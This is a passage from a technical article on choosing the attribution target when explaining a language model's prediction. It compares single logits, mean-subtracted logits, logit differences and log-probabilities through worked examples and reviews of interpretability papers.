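# Attribution to a single logit when the input also raises competing tokens

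## What attribution to a single logit measures

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program then picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

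Attribution explains one such prediction by scoring how much each input token, or each component inside the network, contributed to it. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, mentions some of the people who need this, including someone checking whether a false statement in a summary came from the source document and a safety researcher looking for the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful answer.

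*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines a token attribution method as a function that takes the model, the input, the generated text and a list of sources inside the input, and returns one number per source for its influence. Each score has to measure a contribution to some number that comes out of the model, called the attribution target, and the definition leaves open which of the many possible targets to use. One popular choice is the raw score of the predicted token alone, which is easy to work with but can give a wrong impression of why the model preferred that token to the others.

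### From logits to probabilities

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe how a transformer, the usual design for a language model, gets from text to prediction. The model turns each input token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers mixes and updates these lists, and at the last position a final matrix converts the result into one number for each token in the vocabulary. Those numbers are the logits. A logit means little by itself: 5 is a high logit if the others are near 0 and a low one if the others are near 10. To get probabilities, the model applies the softmax, which exponentiates every logit and divides by the sum:

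$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Because of that sum, the probability of the target token (the one whose prediction needs explaining) depends on the logits of all its competitors as well as its own. It can rise because the target's logit went up or because the competitors' logits went down. And if an input word adds 3 to the target and 3 to every serious competitor, the target has gained nothing on them.

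### Four ways to score an input token

Most work on this problem uses one of four families of methods. In each case, the target is the logit $z_t$, and $x_i$ is the embedding of input token $i$.

Gradient norm scores each input token by the size of the gradient of the target logit with respect to that token's embedding, $\lVert \nabla_{x_i} z_t \rVert$. The gradient lists how fast the logit would change if each number in the embedding changed slightly. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) measures its size by adding up the absolute values. The score has no sign, so a token that lowers the target logit can score as high as one that raises it.

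Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the corresponding number in the embedding and adds up the products, $\nabla_{x_i} z_t \cdot x_i$. The signed result estimates how much the logit would fall if the embedding were all zeros. The estimate uses only the local slope, so it can be badly off if the logit changes nonlinearly between the actual embedding and zero.

Erasure measures that loss directly. One removes the token, or sets its embedding to zero, runs the model again and takes the difference, $z_t(x) - z_t(x_{\neg i})$. This costs an extra run for every token. It also has a blind spot, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate with a tiny network in which either of two inputs is enough to drive the output to its ceiling. Remove one and nothing happens, so both look useless. (The gradient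 at that point is zero too, so the gradient methods do no better.)

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the value of the target as "relevance" and passes it back through the network layer by layer. It splits each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it, until all the relevance is assigned to the input tokens. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes the principle as conservation, which means that the scores $R_i$ sum to the output, $f(x) = \sum_i R_i$. Versions of LRP differ in their splitting rules. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original rules give the same scores as gradient times input up to a scaling factor, apart from some adjustments for numerical stability.

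Integrated gradients, a relative of the gradient methods, averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank baseline input to the real one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs.

The formulas for all of these methods also work when the single logit $z_t$ is replaced with the log-probability, the logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary, or the difference between two logits.

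### Paris, London and Rome

In an invented example, a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens receives the prompt "The capital of France is". Before "capital" and "France" have any effect, Paris, London and Rome each have logit 0 and the other 49,997 tokens have logit −10. "Capital" adds 3 to the logit of each of the three cities. "France" adds 2 to the logit of Paris and changes no other logit. Paris ends up at 5, and London and Rome at 3.

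Single-logit attribution gives "capital" a score of 3 and "France" a score of 2. All four methods agree on these scores in a model this simple, so a more sophisticated method would not change the ranking. If each word's embedding is 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent, the slopes are 3 and 2, erasing the words lowers the logit by 3 and 2 respectively, and LRP splits the total of 5 in the same way.

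The probabilities give a different picture:

| Words present | Paris logit | London and Rome logits | Probability of Paris | London and Rome together | All other tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 5 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| "France" only | 2 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| "capital" only | 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Removing "capital" lowers the probability of Paris from 0.78 to 0.63. Removing "France" lowers it to 0.32, a loss about three times as large, and leaves a three-way tie. The order of removal hardly matters. Starting from neither word, adding "capital" raises the probability by 0.13 and adding "France" raises it by 0.44. "France" therefore makes the model answer Paris, even though it has the lower score.

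"Capital" lowers the combined probability of the 49,997 irrelevant tokens from 0.19 to 0.01, and most of that probability goes to Paris. It doesn't separate Paris from London, because the gap between their logits is 2 with or without the word. The scores of 3 and 2 correctly describe what raised the Paris logit, but they don't explain why Paris is the most likely token.

The example also depends on its numbers. If the other tokens start at −4 instead of −10, they together hold most of the probability and become Paris's main competition. The single-logit ranking is then correct, because removing "capital" lowers the probability of Paris slightly more (by 0.126) than removing "France" does (by 0.114). Attribution to a single logit is misleading when an input raises the target together with its main competitors, and how often that happens in a trained model has to be measured.

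Yin and Neubig argue that this happens often, because a language model has to settle many things at once when it picks a word (part of speech, number, tense, meaning) and one set of scores combines the evidence for all of them. Their example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, continues with "barking". They report that gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, in this case "from". That is partly reasonable, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" fit equally well. "From" corresponds to "capital" here, and one would have expected "dog" to correspond to "France".

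### Why people explain one logit anyway

The obvious attraction is simplicity. A logit is a single number that the model computes anyway, and nobody has to decide which competitors count.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) deliberately left out competing classes in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, which later work cites for gradient-based saliency maps. To generate an image that a classifier would treat as typical of a given class, they maximised the class's score before the softmax, because a class's probability can be raised merely by lowering the scores of other classes. This is a good reason if the question is which image the network treats as typical of a goose, but not if the question is why it predicted goose rather than swan, since evidence against swan is then part of the answer. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) notes that scores computed before the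 softmax show the evidence for or against one class without considering the others. Its maps for similar classes, such as different dog breeds, look very alike before the softmax and rather different after it.

A better argument for the logit, and the usual one, is that once the model is nearly certain, further evidence can hardly raise the probability, so attribution to the probability shrinks even where the evidence is strong. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a sigmoid, which is the softmax for a choice between two outcomes. Let the logit be $x_1 + x_2$, with both inputs starting from zero. When $x_1$ is 50 and $x_2$ is 0, the output rises from 0.5 to almost exactly 1, and $x_1$ gets all the credit, a contribution of 0.5. When both are 100, the output rises by almost the same amount, but the two inputs share the credit at 0.25 each, so the score for $x_1$ halves even though its evidence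 has doubled. Attribution to the logit gives $x_1$ 50 in the first case and 100 in the second, which is surely what one wants when comparing scores across inputs. In the same passage, Shrikumar and colleagues point out that a logit, unlike the softmax output, does not depend on the other classes, and they propose subtracting the mean contribution over all classes.

Logits are additive. The last step from the network's internal state to a logit is linear (apart from some rescaling), so one can split a logit exactly into the contributions of individual components, which is the basis of direct logit attribution. Integrated gradients and LRP are meant to give input tokens scores that add up in a similar way. People rely on this property too much, because the sums can fail in practice. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) observes that AttnLRP,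 a version of LRP for transformers, does not conserve total relevance when it passes through the softmax inside the attention layers. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a model that routes each token through a few of many sub-networks, and the scores missed their expected total by a median of 56% with 20 integration steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200.

Even when the attributions sum correctly to the logit, that total may be uninformative. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) report in *Every Component Is a Lookup* that GPT-2's raw target logits sit around −100. This level is an arbitrary offset, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but LRP still distributes it over the input. As a result, total relevance was negative on 99.5% of their examples, which inverted the relevance map. To test AttnLRP, they blanked out tokens from most to least relevant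 and then in the reverse order, and checked whether the target's probability fell faster in the first case. AttnLRP passed this test on 6% of sentences with the raw logit and on 99% with the vocabulary average subtracted from it, while a random ranking would pass on about half. The offset plays no part in the Paris example, but both faults arise because the model's probabilities depend on the differences between logits, not on their absolute level.

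### The practice continues

Recent work still uses a single raw logit as the attribution target. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, tested whether attribution scores can predict brain activity. They used fMRI recordings of 147 people listening to spoken stories. For GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2, they slid a ten-word window through each story and computed how much each word in the window contributed to the model's prediction of the word that actually came next. They then used linear regression to predict the brain responses from these scores. The attribution target was the raw logit of the next word for gradient norm, gradient times input and integrated gradients, and its softmax probability for erasure.

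The scores did predict brain activity, best of all in the primary auditory cortex, where they reached about 60% of the level that the noise in the recordings allows, and they did so beyond what sound and word rate could account for. Nothing about the choice of target undermines that result, since a feature can be a useful predictor whatever it measures. The interpretation is more delicate. The study describes its scores as each word's contribution to the model's next-word prediction, and reports that the models rely more on content words than on function words. With a raw logit as the target, a word that lifts fifty plausible continuations together counts as fully as a word that singles out the right one. The comparison between methods has a further wrinkle. Gradient norm and gradient times input matched the brain data better than erasure did, but erasure had a different target as well as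 a different procedure, so one can't tell which of the two made the difference. (Integrated gradients also did worse, and it used the raw logit, so the target is unlikely to be the whole story.)

*Who is In Charge?* (2025), which studies how models handle conflicting instructions, also attributes to a single logit. It scores each position in the prompt by how far the information that attention carries from that position points in the direction of the token with the highest logit. Nguyen's paper argues for stating exactly which quantity an attribution explains, and every row of its table of settings for ordinary language models lists a log-probability, but its experiments use the logit of the generated token by default.

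Practice varies. According to Nguyen, the software packages Inseq and Captum typically use the log-probability of the next token, and *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for models that write out their reasoning, builds its target from next-token probabilities. The choice affects the results. When Nguyen switched the target from the logit to the log-probability on 120 questions, the two rankings of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.57, and on average two of the top five tokens changed. Nguyen tested only one method on one model, and some of the disagreement may be numerical noise, because the sums failed badly on that same model.

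When two attribution targets give different scores, the disagreement doesn't show which is right. It helps to separate two questions. The first is whether attribution to a single logit misleads in real models and on real text, by giving high scores to inputs that did little to make the target token win. The second is whether a contrast, meaning any target that subtracts something for the competing tokens, does better. Even if the single logit misleads, a contrast may not do better, because someone has to choose what to subtract, and a bad choice can produce scores that look sharper but are no closer to what the model relied on.

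## What the softmax formula implies for the choice of target

The probabilities that come out of a softmax do not depend on any amount that all the logits share. Add a number $c$ to every logit, and the probability of the target token becomes

$$\frac{e^{z_t+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_t}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_t$$

The factor $e^c$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The number $c$ can vary between prompts, as long as it is the same for every token in the vocabulary.

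An input token whose only effect is to raise every logit by 3 therefore does not change the prediction, but single-logit attribution still gives it a score of 3.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, prove the same thing for gradients. When logit $j$ changes slightly, the target's probability changes at the rate $p_t(\delta_{tj} - p_j)$, where $\delta_{tj}$ is 1 if $j$ is the target and 0 otherwise. If an input moves every logit at the same rate $K$, the total effect on the probability is

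$$p_t \sum_j (\delta_{tj} - p_j)\,K = p_t\,(1-1)\,K = 0$$

Here too, $K$ can take any value. Two inputs with rates $K_1$ and $K_2$ are equally irrelevant, but a map of logit gradients could show either as far more important than the other. Lerma and Lucas add that two training runs might produce networks with the same probabilities but opposite rankings of those inputs. They don't give an example, but the usual training loss doesn't prevent this, because it depends on the logits only through the probabilities.

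Such a pair is easy to construct. A language model's final matrix has one row per token, and (leaving aside some rescaling) the logit of token $j$ is the dot product of row $j$ with the model's last internal state $h$. Adding the same vector $v$ to every row changes every logit by $v \cdot h$, an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. The altered model gives the same probabilities as the original on every text, but its single-logit attributions can differ by any amount. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) and *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploit this in image classifiers. The two models do differ internally, but that difference doesn't affect which token comes next.

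### The remedy in DeepLIFT

An early remedy came with DeepLIFT, an attribution method that runs the network on the real input and on a neutral reference input, and divides the change in the output among the parts of the input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, the first version of the method, look at a unit $x$ that feeds the last layer before the softmax. Write $w_{xi}$ for its weight to the logit of class $i$. If that weight is the same for all classes, the unit's contribution cancels in the softmax, for the reason above. They therefore suggest replacing each weight with

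$$\bar{w}_{xi} = w_{xi} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i'} w_{xi'}$$

where $n$ is the number of classes. This takes the same amount off every logit, so the probabilities stay as they were. A unit with equal weights to all classes now has weights of zero, and gets a score of zero.

The 2017 version of DeepLIFT leaves the weights alone and corrects the finished scores. If $C_{x,i}$ is the contribution of input $x$ to the logit of class $i$, the corrected contribution is

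$$C'_{x,i} = C_{x,i} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} C_{x,j}$$

The two corrections give the same result, because DeepLIFT passes scores back through a linear last layer in proportion to its weights. Both amount to attributing to the mean-subtracted logit, which is the target logit minus the average of all the logits.

The justification that Shrikumar and colleagues give in 2017 is one sentence long: subtracting a fixed value from all the inputs of a softmax leaves its output unchanged. That shows that the subtraction is harmless, but it doesn't single out the mean. Suppose one subtracts any weighted average of the logits, with weights $a_j$ that sum to 1, and so explains

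$$z_t - \sum_j a_j z_j$$

An input that adds $c$ to every logit now scores $c - c\sum_j a_j = 0$. Equal weights give DeepLIFT's version, but putting all the weight on one competitor or weighting the tokens by their probabilities would also give zero. Shift-invariance is a minimum requirement, and it does not determine which competitors should count.

The 2017 paper's test on handwritten digits doesn't help to decide either, because it ranks pixels by the difference between their scores for two digits, and the mean cancels out of that difference.

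Chen and colleagues apply mean subtraction to language models. Computing and averaging 50,000 attributions would be impractical, so they first subtract the average row of the final matrix from the target token's row and then need only a single pass. To score a component of the network, they apply the model's final rescaling to its output and take the dot product with this centred row. In a footnote, they claim that centring makes the score measure how much the component raises the target token's probability, not just its raw logit. The Paris example below shows that this claim is too strong.

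### Four targets and their gradients

Write $g_j$ for the gradient of token $j$'s logit with respect to whatever one is scoring, such as the embedding of an input token. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a foil $f$ (the one competing token that someone has named), the four targets are:

| Attribution target | Formula | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Single logit | $z_t$ | $g_t$ |
| Mean-subtracted logit | $z_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_j z_j$ | $g_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_j g_j$ |
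| Logit difference | $z_t - z_f$ | $g_t - g_f$ |
| Log-probability | $z_t - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ | $g_t - \sum_j p_j\, g_j$ |

The first three gradients follow at once, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. The fourth takes one more step. The logarithm of the softmax formula is $\log p_t = z_t - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the gradient of the second term is

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{z_j} g_j}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = \sum_j p_j\, g_j$$

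Because the probabilities sum to 1, one can write $g_t$ as $\sum_j p_j\, g_t$ and combine the two sums. The term for $j = t$ is zero, which leaves

$$\nabla \log p_t = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j\,(g_t - g_j)$$

The gradient of the log-probability is thus a sum of logit-difference gradients, one for each competing token, weighted by that token's probability. A competitor with a probability of 0.2 gets 200 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.001. Because the model's predicted probabilities set the weights, the analyst doesn't have to choose a foil.

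This target is also the negative of the standard training loss for a correct token, $-\log p_t$, so the gradient of the loss is the one above with the sign reversed. Lerma and Lucas point out that the gradient of the target logit captures only part of an input's effect on the loss, and that the rest requires the gradients of all the other logits.

The gradient of the probability is $p_t \nabla \log p_t$, which points in the same direction as $\nabla \log p_t$. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the corresponding formula for Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map of the image regions behind a classifier's output. The map for the probability of class $t$ equals $p_t \sum_{j \neq t} p_j (E_t - E_j)$, where $E_j$ is the map for the logit of class $j$. A region that supports classes $t$ and $j$ equally cancels in $E_t - E_j$. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*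 (2025) concludes that starting from the softmax output instead of the logit already yields a weighted contrastive explanation.

The gradients of the target token's logit and probability, $g_t$ and $p_t(g_t - \sum_j p_j g_j)$, generally point in different directions, so the choice between them can change the attribution scores. The Inseq tutorial *Custom Attribution Targets for Contrastive Attribution* gives the next token's probability as the default target, partly on the incorrect grounds that moving from logits to probabilities does not affect the scores. Nguyen used integrated gradients to rank prompt tokens for each target and found a correlation of 0.62 between the rankings.

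For the logit difference there is also a geometric reading, which Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, use to build explanations of text classifiers. Let $w_t$ and $w_f$ be the rows of the final matrix for the target and the foil, and let $u = w_t - w_f$. The model prefers the target to the foil exactly when $u \cdot h$ is positive. Any direction at right angles to $u$ supports both outcomes equally, so Jacovi and colleagues discard all of those directions and keep only the part of $h$ that lies along $u$:

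$$\frac{u\,u^\top}{u^\top u}\,h$$

They say in a footnote that discarding the other directions leaves the logits of the target and the foil unchanged. Strictly, only the difference between the two logits stays the same, because both can shift by the same amount. They measure the effect of an intervention by the change in $p_t/(p_t+p_f)$, the target's share of the two tokens' combined probability. The softmax denominators cancel in that fraction, which equals $1/(1+e^{-(z_t - z_f)})$, so the measure depends only on the logit difference.

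### What happens near certainty

Log-probability has a weakness that the three other targets lack. The weights $p_j$ of the competitors add up to $1 - p_t$, and one can take that factor out:

$$\nabla \log p_t = (1-p_t)\left(g_t - \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{p_j}{1-p_t}\, g_j\right)$$

The weights inside the brackets sum to 1 again. The factor is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.001 at a probability of 0.999, so in the second case every input token's score is tiny.

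The expression in brackets is the gradient of the log-odds, $\log \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$. In terms of logits, the log-odds are $z_t - \log \sum_{j \neq t} e^{z_j}$, the target logit minus a soft maximum of the competing ones. Their gradient weights competing tokens by probability and does not fade as the model becomes certain. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses the log-odds when fitting a linear model that predicts how the output changes as sources are removed, because log-odds can take any value and so suit a linear model better than probabilities do.

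For a single prediction, this shrinking does not change how a method that uses only the gradient at the actual input ranks the tokens. The factor $1 - p_t$ is the same for every input token, and so is the factor $p_t$ by which the gradients of the probability and the log-probability differ. Gradient norm and gradient times input therefore rank the tokens identically for the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds.

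Integrated gradients, however, averages gradients along a path on which $p_t$ keeps changing, so the factors weight different parts of the path differently. This fits Nguyen's result that the rankings for probability and log-probability had a correlation of only 0.47, although each is an increasing function of the other. The numerical trouble with that model may explain some of the disagreement. In an example image from Lerma and Lucas, switching between probability and log-probability made a barely visible difference with Grad-CAM, which uses one gradient, and a noticeable difference with a variant that collects gradients along a path.

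Erasure has the same saturation problem. In the sigmoid example of Shrikumar and colleagues, two inputs are each 100, and removing either one lowers the logit from 200 to 100. The log-probability stays almost exactly 0, so each input scores almost 0 if the log-probability is the target, but 100 if the target is the log-odds.

The factor also matters when someone adds up scores from several predictions, because the most confident ones add little to the total. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found this in a related problem, tracing a model's answer to the training documents it was learned from. They trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. The usual method compares the gradient of the answer's loss with the gradient of each document's loss, which is a sum over all the tokens in the document. The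 trained model often predicts the tokens that state the fact with great confidence, so their gradients nearly vanish.

In one setting, 50 documents taught each fact and an equal number of decoys imitated the wording of the questions. With the simplest gradient method, the 50 top-ranked documents included only 1% of those that taught the fact when the target was log-probability, and 35% when it was log-odds. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised these figures to 30% and 100%. These results concern training data, not prompts, but a similar dilution seems likely whenever someone sums input attributions over a generated answer, since most answers mix near-certain tokens with uncertain ones.

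### Subtracting scores and scoring a difference

One way to get a contrastive attribution is to explain the logit difference directly. Another is to explain the target and the foil separately and subtract the second set of scores from the first. For gradient times input these come to the same thing:

$$(g_t - g_f)\cdot x_i = g_t \cdot x_i - g_f \cdot x_i$$

It also works for erasure, where one can rearrange the four logits in either order, and for integrated gradients if both attributions use the same baseline. It works for LRP as long as the splitting rules depend only on the network's activations and not on the relevance passing through.

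Gradient norm is an exception. Suppose the target's gradient with respect to some embedding is $(3, 0)$ and the foil's is $(0, 3)$. Both have a norm of 3 (adding up absolute values, as Yin and Neubig do), so subtracting the norms gives 0, as though the embedding had no bearing on the choice. The difference of the gradients is $(3, -3)$, and its norm of 6 shows that moving the embedding in the right direction would quickly change the gap between the two logits. But the norm has no sign, so it doesn't indicate which token the input favours.

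Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, state the general rule as target scores minus foil scores. For gradient norm they rightly depart from it, following Yin and Neubig, and take the norm of the difference. For integrated gradients and KernelSHAP (a method that fits a linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input) they do something else again, and divide each set of scores by its overall length before subtracting:

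$$\frac{S^t}{\lVert S^t \rVert} - \frac{S^f}{\lVert S^f \rVert}$$

Scaling each token's scores to length 1 before subtracting breaks the cancellation that makes a contrast useful. In the Paris model, "capital" and "France" score 3 and 2 for Paris, and 3 and 0 for London. After scaling, the scores are 0.83 and 0.55 for Paris, and 1 and 0 for London. Subtracting gives "capital" a score of −0.17, which makes it evidence for London even though it raises both cities' logits by the same amount. An input that raises every logit equally can get a nonzero score in the same way. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results therefore don't show how well these two methods explain a logit difference.

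### Paris again

In the invented model of the previous section, "capital" adds 3 to the logits of Paris, London and Rome, "France" adds 2 to the logit of Paris alone, and the other 49,997 tokens stay at −10. Suppose "The" also adds 3 to all 50,000 logits, which changes no probability. The table shows how much erasing each word lowers each target. The numbers are calculated from this invented model and don't come from a paper or trained network.

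| Attribution target | "The" | "capital" | "France" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris logit | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Paris logit minus the average logit | 0 | 2.9998 | 1.99996 |
| Paris logit minus London logit | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Paris logit minus "banana" logit | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Log-probability of Paris | 0 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Log-odds of Paris | 0 | 0.70 | 2 |

Every contrast gives "The" its proper score of 0. They part ways over "capital".

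Subtracting the mean makes practically no difference to it. "Capital" raises three logits by 3 each, which adds 9 to the sum and 0.00018 to the average. In general, an input that raises $k$ out of $V$ tokens by an amount $a$ (the target among them) gets a mean-subtracted score of

$$a\left(1 - \frac{k}{V}\right)$$

The word "capital" would lose half its score only if it raised the logits of 25,000 tokens. In the 2017 DeepLIFT paper's digit classifier, an input that raised three of the ten classes by 3 would score 2.1 instead of 3, so subtracting the mean has some effect there. In a language model, almost all of the vocabulary is implausible for any given prompt, and those implausible tokens dominate the average.

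The footnote by Chen and colleagues is wrong to treat mean subtraction as a measure of how much a word raises the probability of Paris. If it were, "France" would score higher than "capital", because erasing "France" lowers that probability by 0.46 and erasing "capital" lowers it by 0.14. The subtraction removes an offset common to the whole vocabulary. Their tests on GPT-2 showed that this is valuable, but the offset is a different problem from competition among a few plausible tokens.

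With London as the foil, "capital" gets 0 and "France" gets 2, which are the right scores for explaining why the model predicted Paris rather than London. (On the measure of Jacovi and colleagues, Paris's share of the pair stays at 0.88 without "capital" and falls to 0.50 without "France".) With "banana", one of the tokens at −10, as the foil, the scores return to 3 and 2. These are also correct, because "capital" does more than "France" to put Paris ahead of "banana", but that comparison isn't the one of interest. A foil with very low probability therefore brings back the ranking that the contrast was meant to correct.

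The contrastive example in Inseq's tutorial subtracts probabilities instead of logits, so its result also depends on the other tokens. Erasing "capital" lowers the gap between the probabilities of Paris and London from 0.67 to 0.55, so "capital" gets a score of 0.12 even though it doesn't change the difference between their logits. The score arises because "capital" shifts probability from irrelevant tokens to Paris and London, and Paris gets most of it because it is already more likely.

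Log-probability puts "France" well ahead without anyone naming a foil, and leaves "capital" with a modest 0.20 for shutting out the irrelevant tokens. Unlike the single logit, though, it gives different numbers under different methods, because the weights of the competitors change as words come and go:

| Method, with the log-probability of Paris as the target | "capital" | "France" |
|---|---|---|
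| Gradient times input | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Erasure | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients, with both words absent as the baseline | 0.42 | 0.99 |

Gradient times input uses the weights at the full prompt, where the irrelevant tokens hold 1% of the probability, so suppressing them further adds almost nothing to the score. Integrated gradients starts with neither word present, where the irrelevant tokens hold 43%. The two words rank the same in all three rows, but the ratio between their scores ranges from about 2 to about 12, so the size of a log-probability score means little unless the method is named.

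In the variant where the irrelevant tokens start at −4 and are Paris's main competition, erasure with the log-probability as the target gives "capital" 2.82 and "France" 1.88, close to the mean-subtracted scores. With London as the foil, "capital" still gets 0 and "France" 2, although London now has a probability of less than 2%. The log-probability weights competing tokens by their probability, so it adjusts when the main competitors change, while a fixed foil has to be chosen again.

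### Which competition each target removes

Mean subtraction removes only an input's average effect across the vocabulary. It takes little compute, requires no judgement about the prompt, and removes arbitrary offsets like the one in GPT-2. But it is unlikely to distinguish "capital" from "France". In Yin and Neubig's example, it is also unlikely to remove much of the credit that "from" gets for favouring verbs in "-ing", unless those verbs make up a large part of the vocabulary.

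A logit difference removes everything that the target shares with the foil and does not depend on the logits of any other tokens. If a word added to the Paris prompt raises Rome's logit by 4 and affects nothing else, Rome overtakes Paris, whose probability drops from 0.78 to 0.12. The word's score is 0 when the target is the logit difference between Paris and London, and −1.89 when it is the log-probability of Paris. Using a group of tokens as the foil can guard against this problem. Chen and colleagues do so for sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model can complete with any later year. They explain the average logit of the valid years minus the average logit of the invalid ones. This works when the relevant alternatives form a known set, which is easier to arrange in a designed task than in ordinary text.

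Log-probability and log-odds remove what the target shares with the tokens that currently hold the rest of the probability, so gradient methods can miss an input's effect on a token it has already made unlikely. Suppose a word in the prompt lowers Lyon's logit from 6 to −10. Without that word, Lyon would be the most likely answer and Paris would have a probability of 0.25, so erasure gives the word a score of 1.14 with the log-probability of Paris as the target. But at the actual prompt, Lyon's probability is about two in ten million. Gradient times input weights the effect on Lyon's logit by that probability and gives the word a score of 0.000004. The more an input has suppressed a competing token, the less of that effect a local gradient of the log-probability captures. Using Lyon as the foil would give the word the full 16, but one would have to suspect Lyon first, and it doesn't appear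 among the model's likely tokens.

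## Experiments on image classifiers

Researchers first tested these ideas on image classifiers, mostly between 2018 and 2024. A classifier computes one logit for each class in a fixed list and applies a softmax, so the formulas above still apply with "class" in place of "token". The attribution scores usually form a heatmap over the image. Most of these classifiers are convolutional networks. Their deeper layers consist of many channels, each of which is a coarse grid that records where some pattern occurs in the image.

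### Why ordinary gradient maps look sensible

Adding the same function of the image to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the gradient of a single logit could in principle be arbitrary. In ordinary networks, however, the pixels with large gradients tend to be ones that people would also call important. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret try to explain this in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*.

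Their idea is to read the logits as a model of the images themselves. Suppose the joint density of an image $x$ and a class $i$ is

$$p(x, i) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Bayes' rule then gives $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$ as the probability of class $i$ for a given image, which is exactly the softmax. If all classes are equally common, the density of images within class $i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i(x)}$, and so

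$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) = \nabla_x z_i(x)$$

On this reading, the logit gradient shows how to make the image more typical of class $i$, rather than what separates class $i$ from the others. Adding a function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies all the class densities by $e^{g(x)}$, up to a constant. This changes which images count as typical but not which class is most likely for a given image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients look sensible when this implicit model happens to resemble the real distribution of images.

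To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first had ordinary training. The second added score matching, a penalty that pulls the implicit model towards the real images, and the third added a penalty that pushes it away from them. The fourth added a penalty on steep gradients. To check the implicit models, they generated images by starting from random inputs and repeatedly following the gradient to increase a class's logit. They then tested whether a separately trained classifier recognised the class.

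| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Pushed away from the real images | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Penalty on steep gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

Srinivas and Fleuret then set the pixels with the lowest attribution scores to the image's average pixel value, which should hardly hurt accuracy if low scores mark unimportant pixels. The networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty did best, and the network pushed away from the real images did worst. Since some networks may tolerate altered pixels better than others, the researchers repeated the test, still using each network's map to choose the pixels but having the ordinary network classify all the altered images. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own map at finding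 pixels it didn't need.

That makes it harder to treat a logit gradient as a record of what one particular network relied on. The experiment is less conclusive as a test of the hypothesis. The gradient penalty gave the most recognisable images without directly using image densities, so perhaps smoothness alone improves both the images and the maps. The ordinary network also assigned higher densities to noisy images than to real ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its gradients look sensible because its implicit model is good.

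Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. They also warn about the common practice of testing attributions by deleting pixels and watching the logit. The change in the logit measures the implicit density again, so they recommend watching the probability or accuracy instead.

Loss-based targets also have a weakness, which the paper's appendix demonstrates. Adding a fine ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$, but can change its slope with respect to each pixel by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 1{,}000{,}000$, the slope can change by up to 1,000. This affects only methods that rely on local slopes. Erasure scores for the loss would change by at most 0.002, whereas adding a function to all the logits can distort single-logit erasure scores by any amount.

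### A heatmap that follows one corner

Lerma and Lucas turn the shift into a working network in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They use Grad-CAM, which computes the gradient of the target score with respect to every unit in a late layer and averages it over the $N$ grid positions of each channel. The result is one weight per channel, and the heatmap is the weighted sum of the channels:

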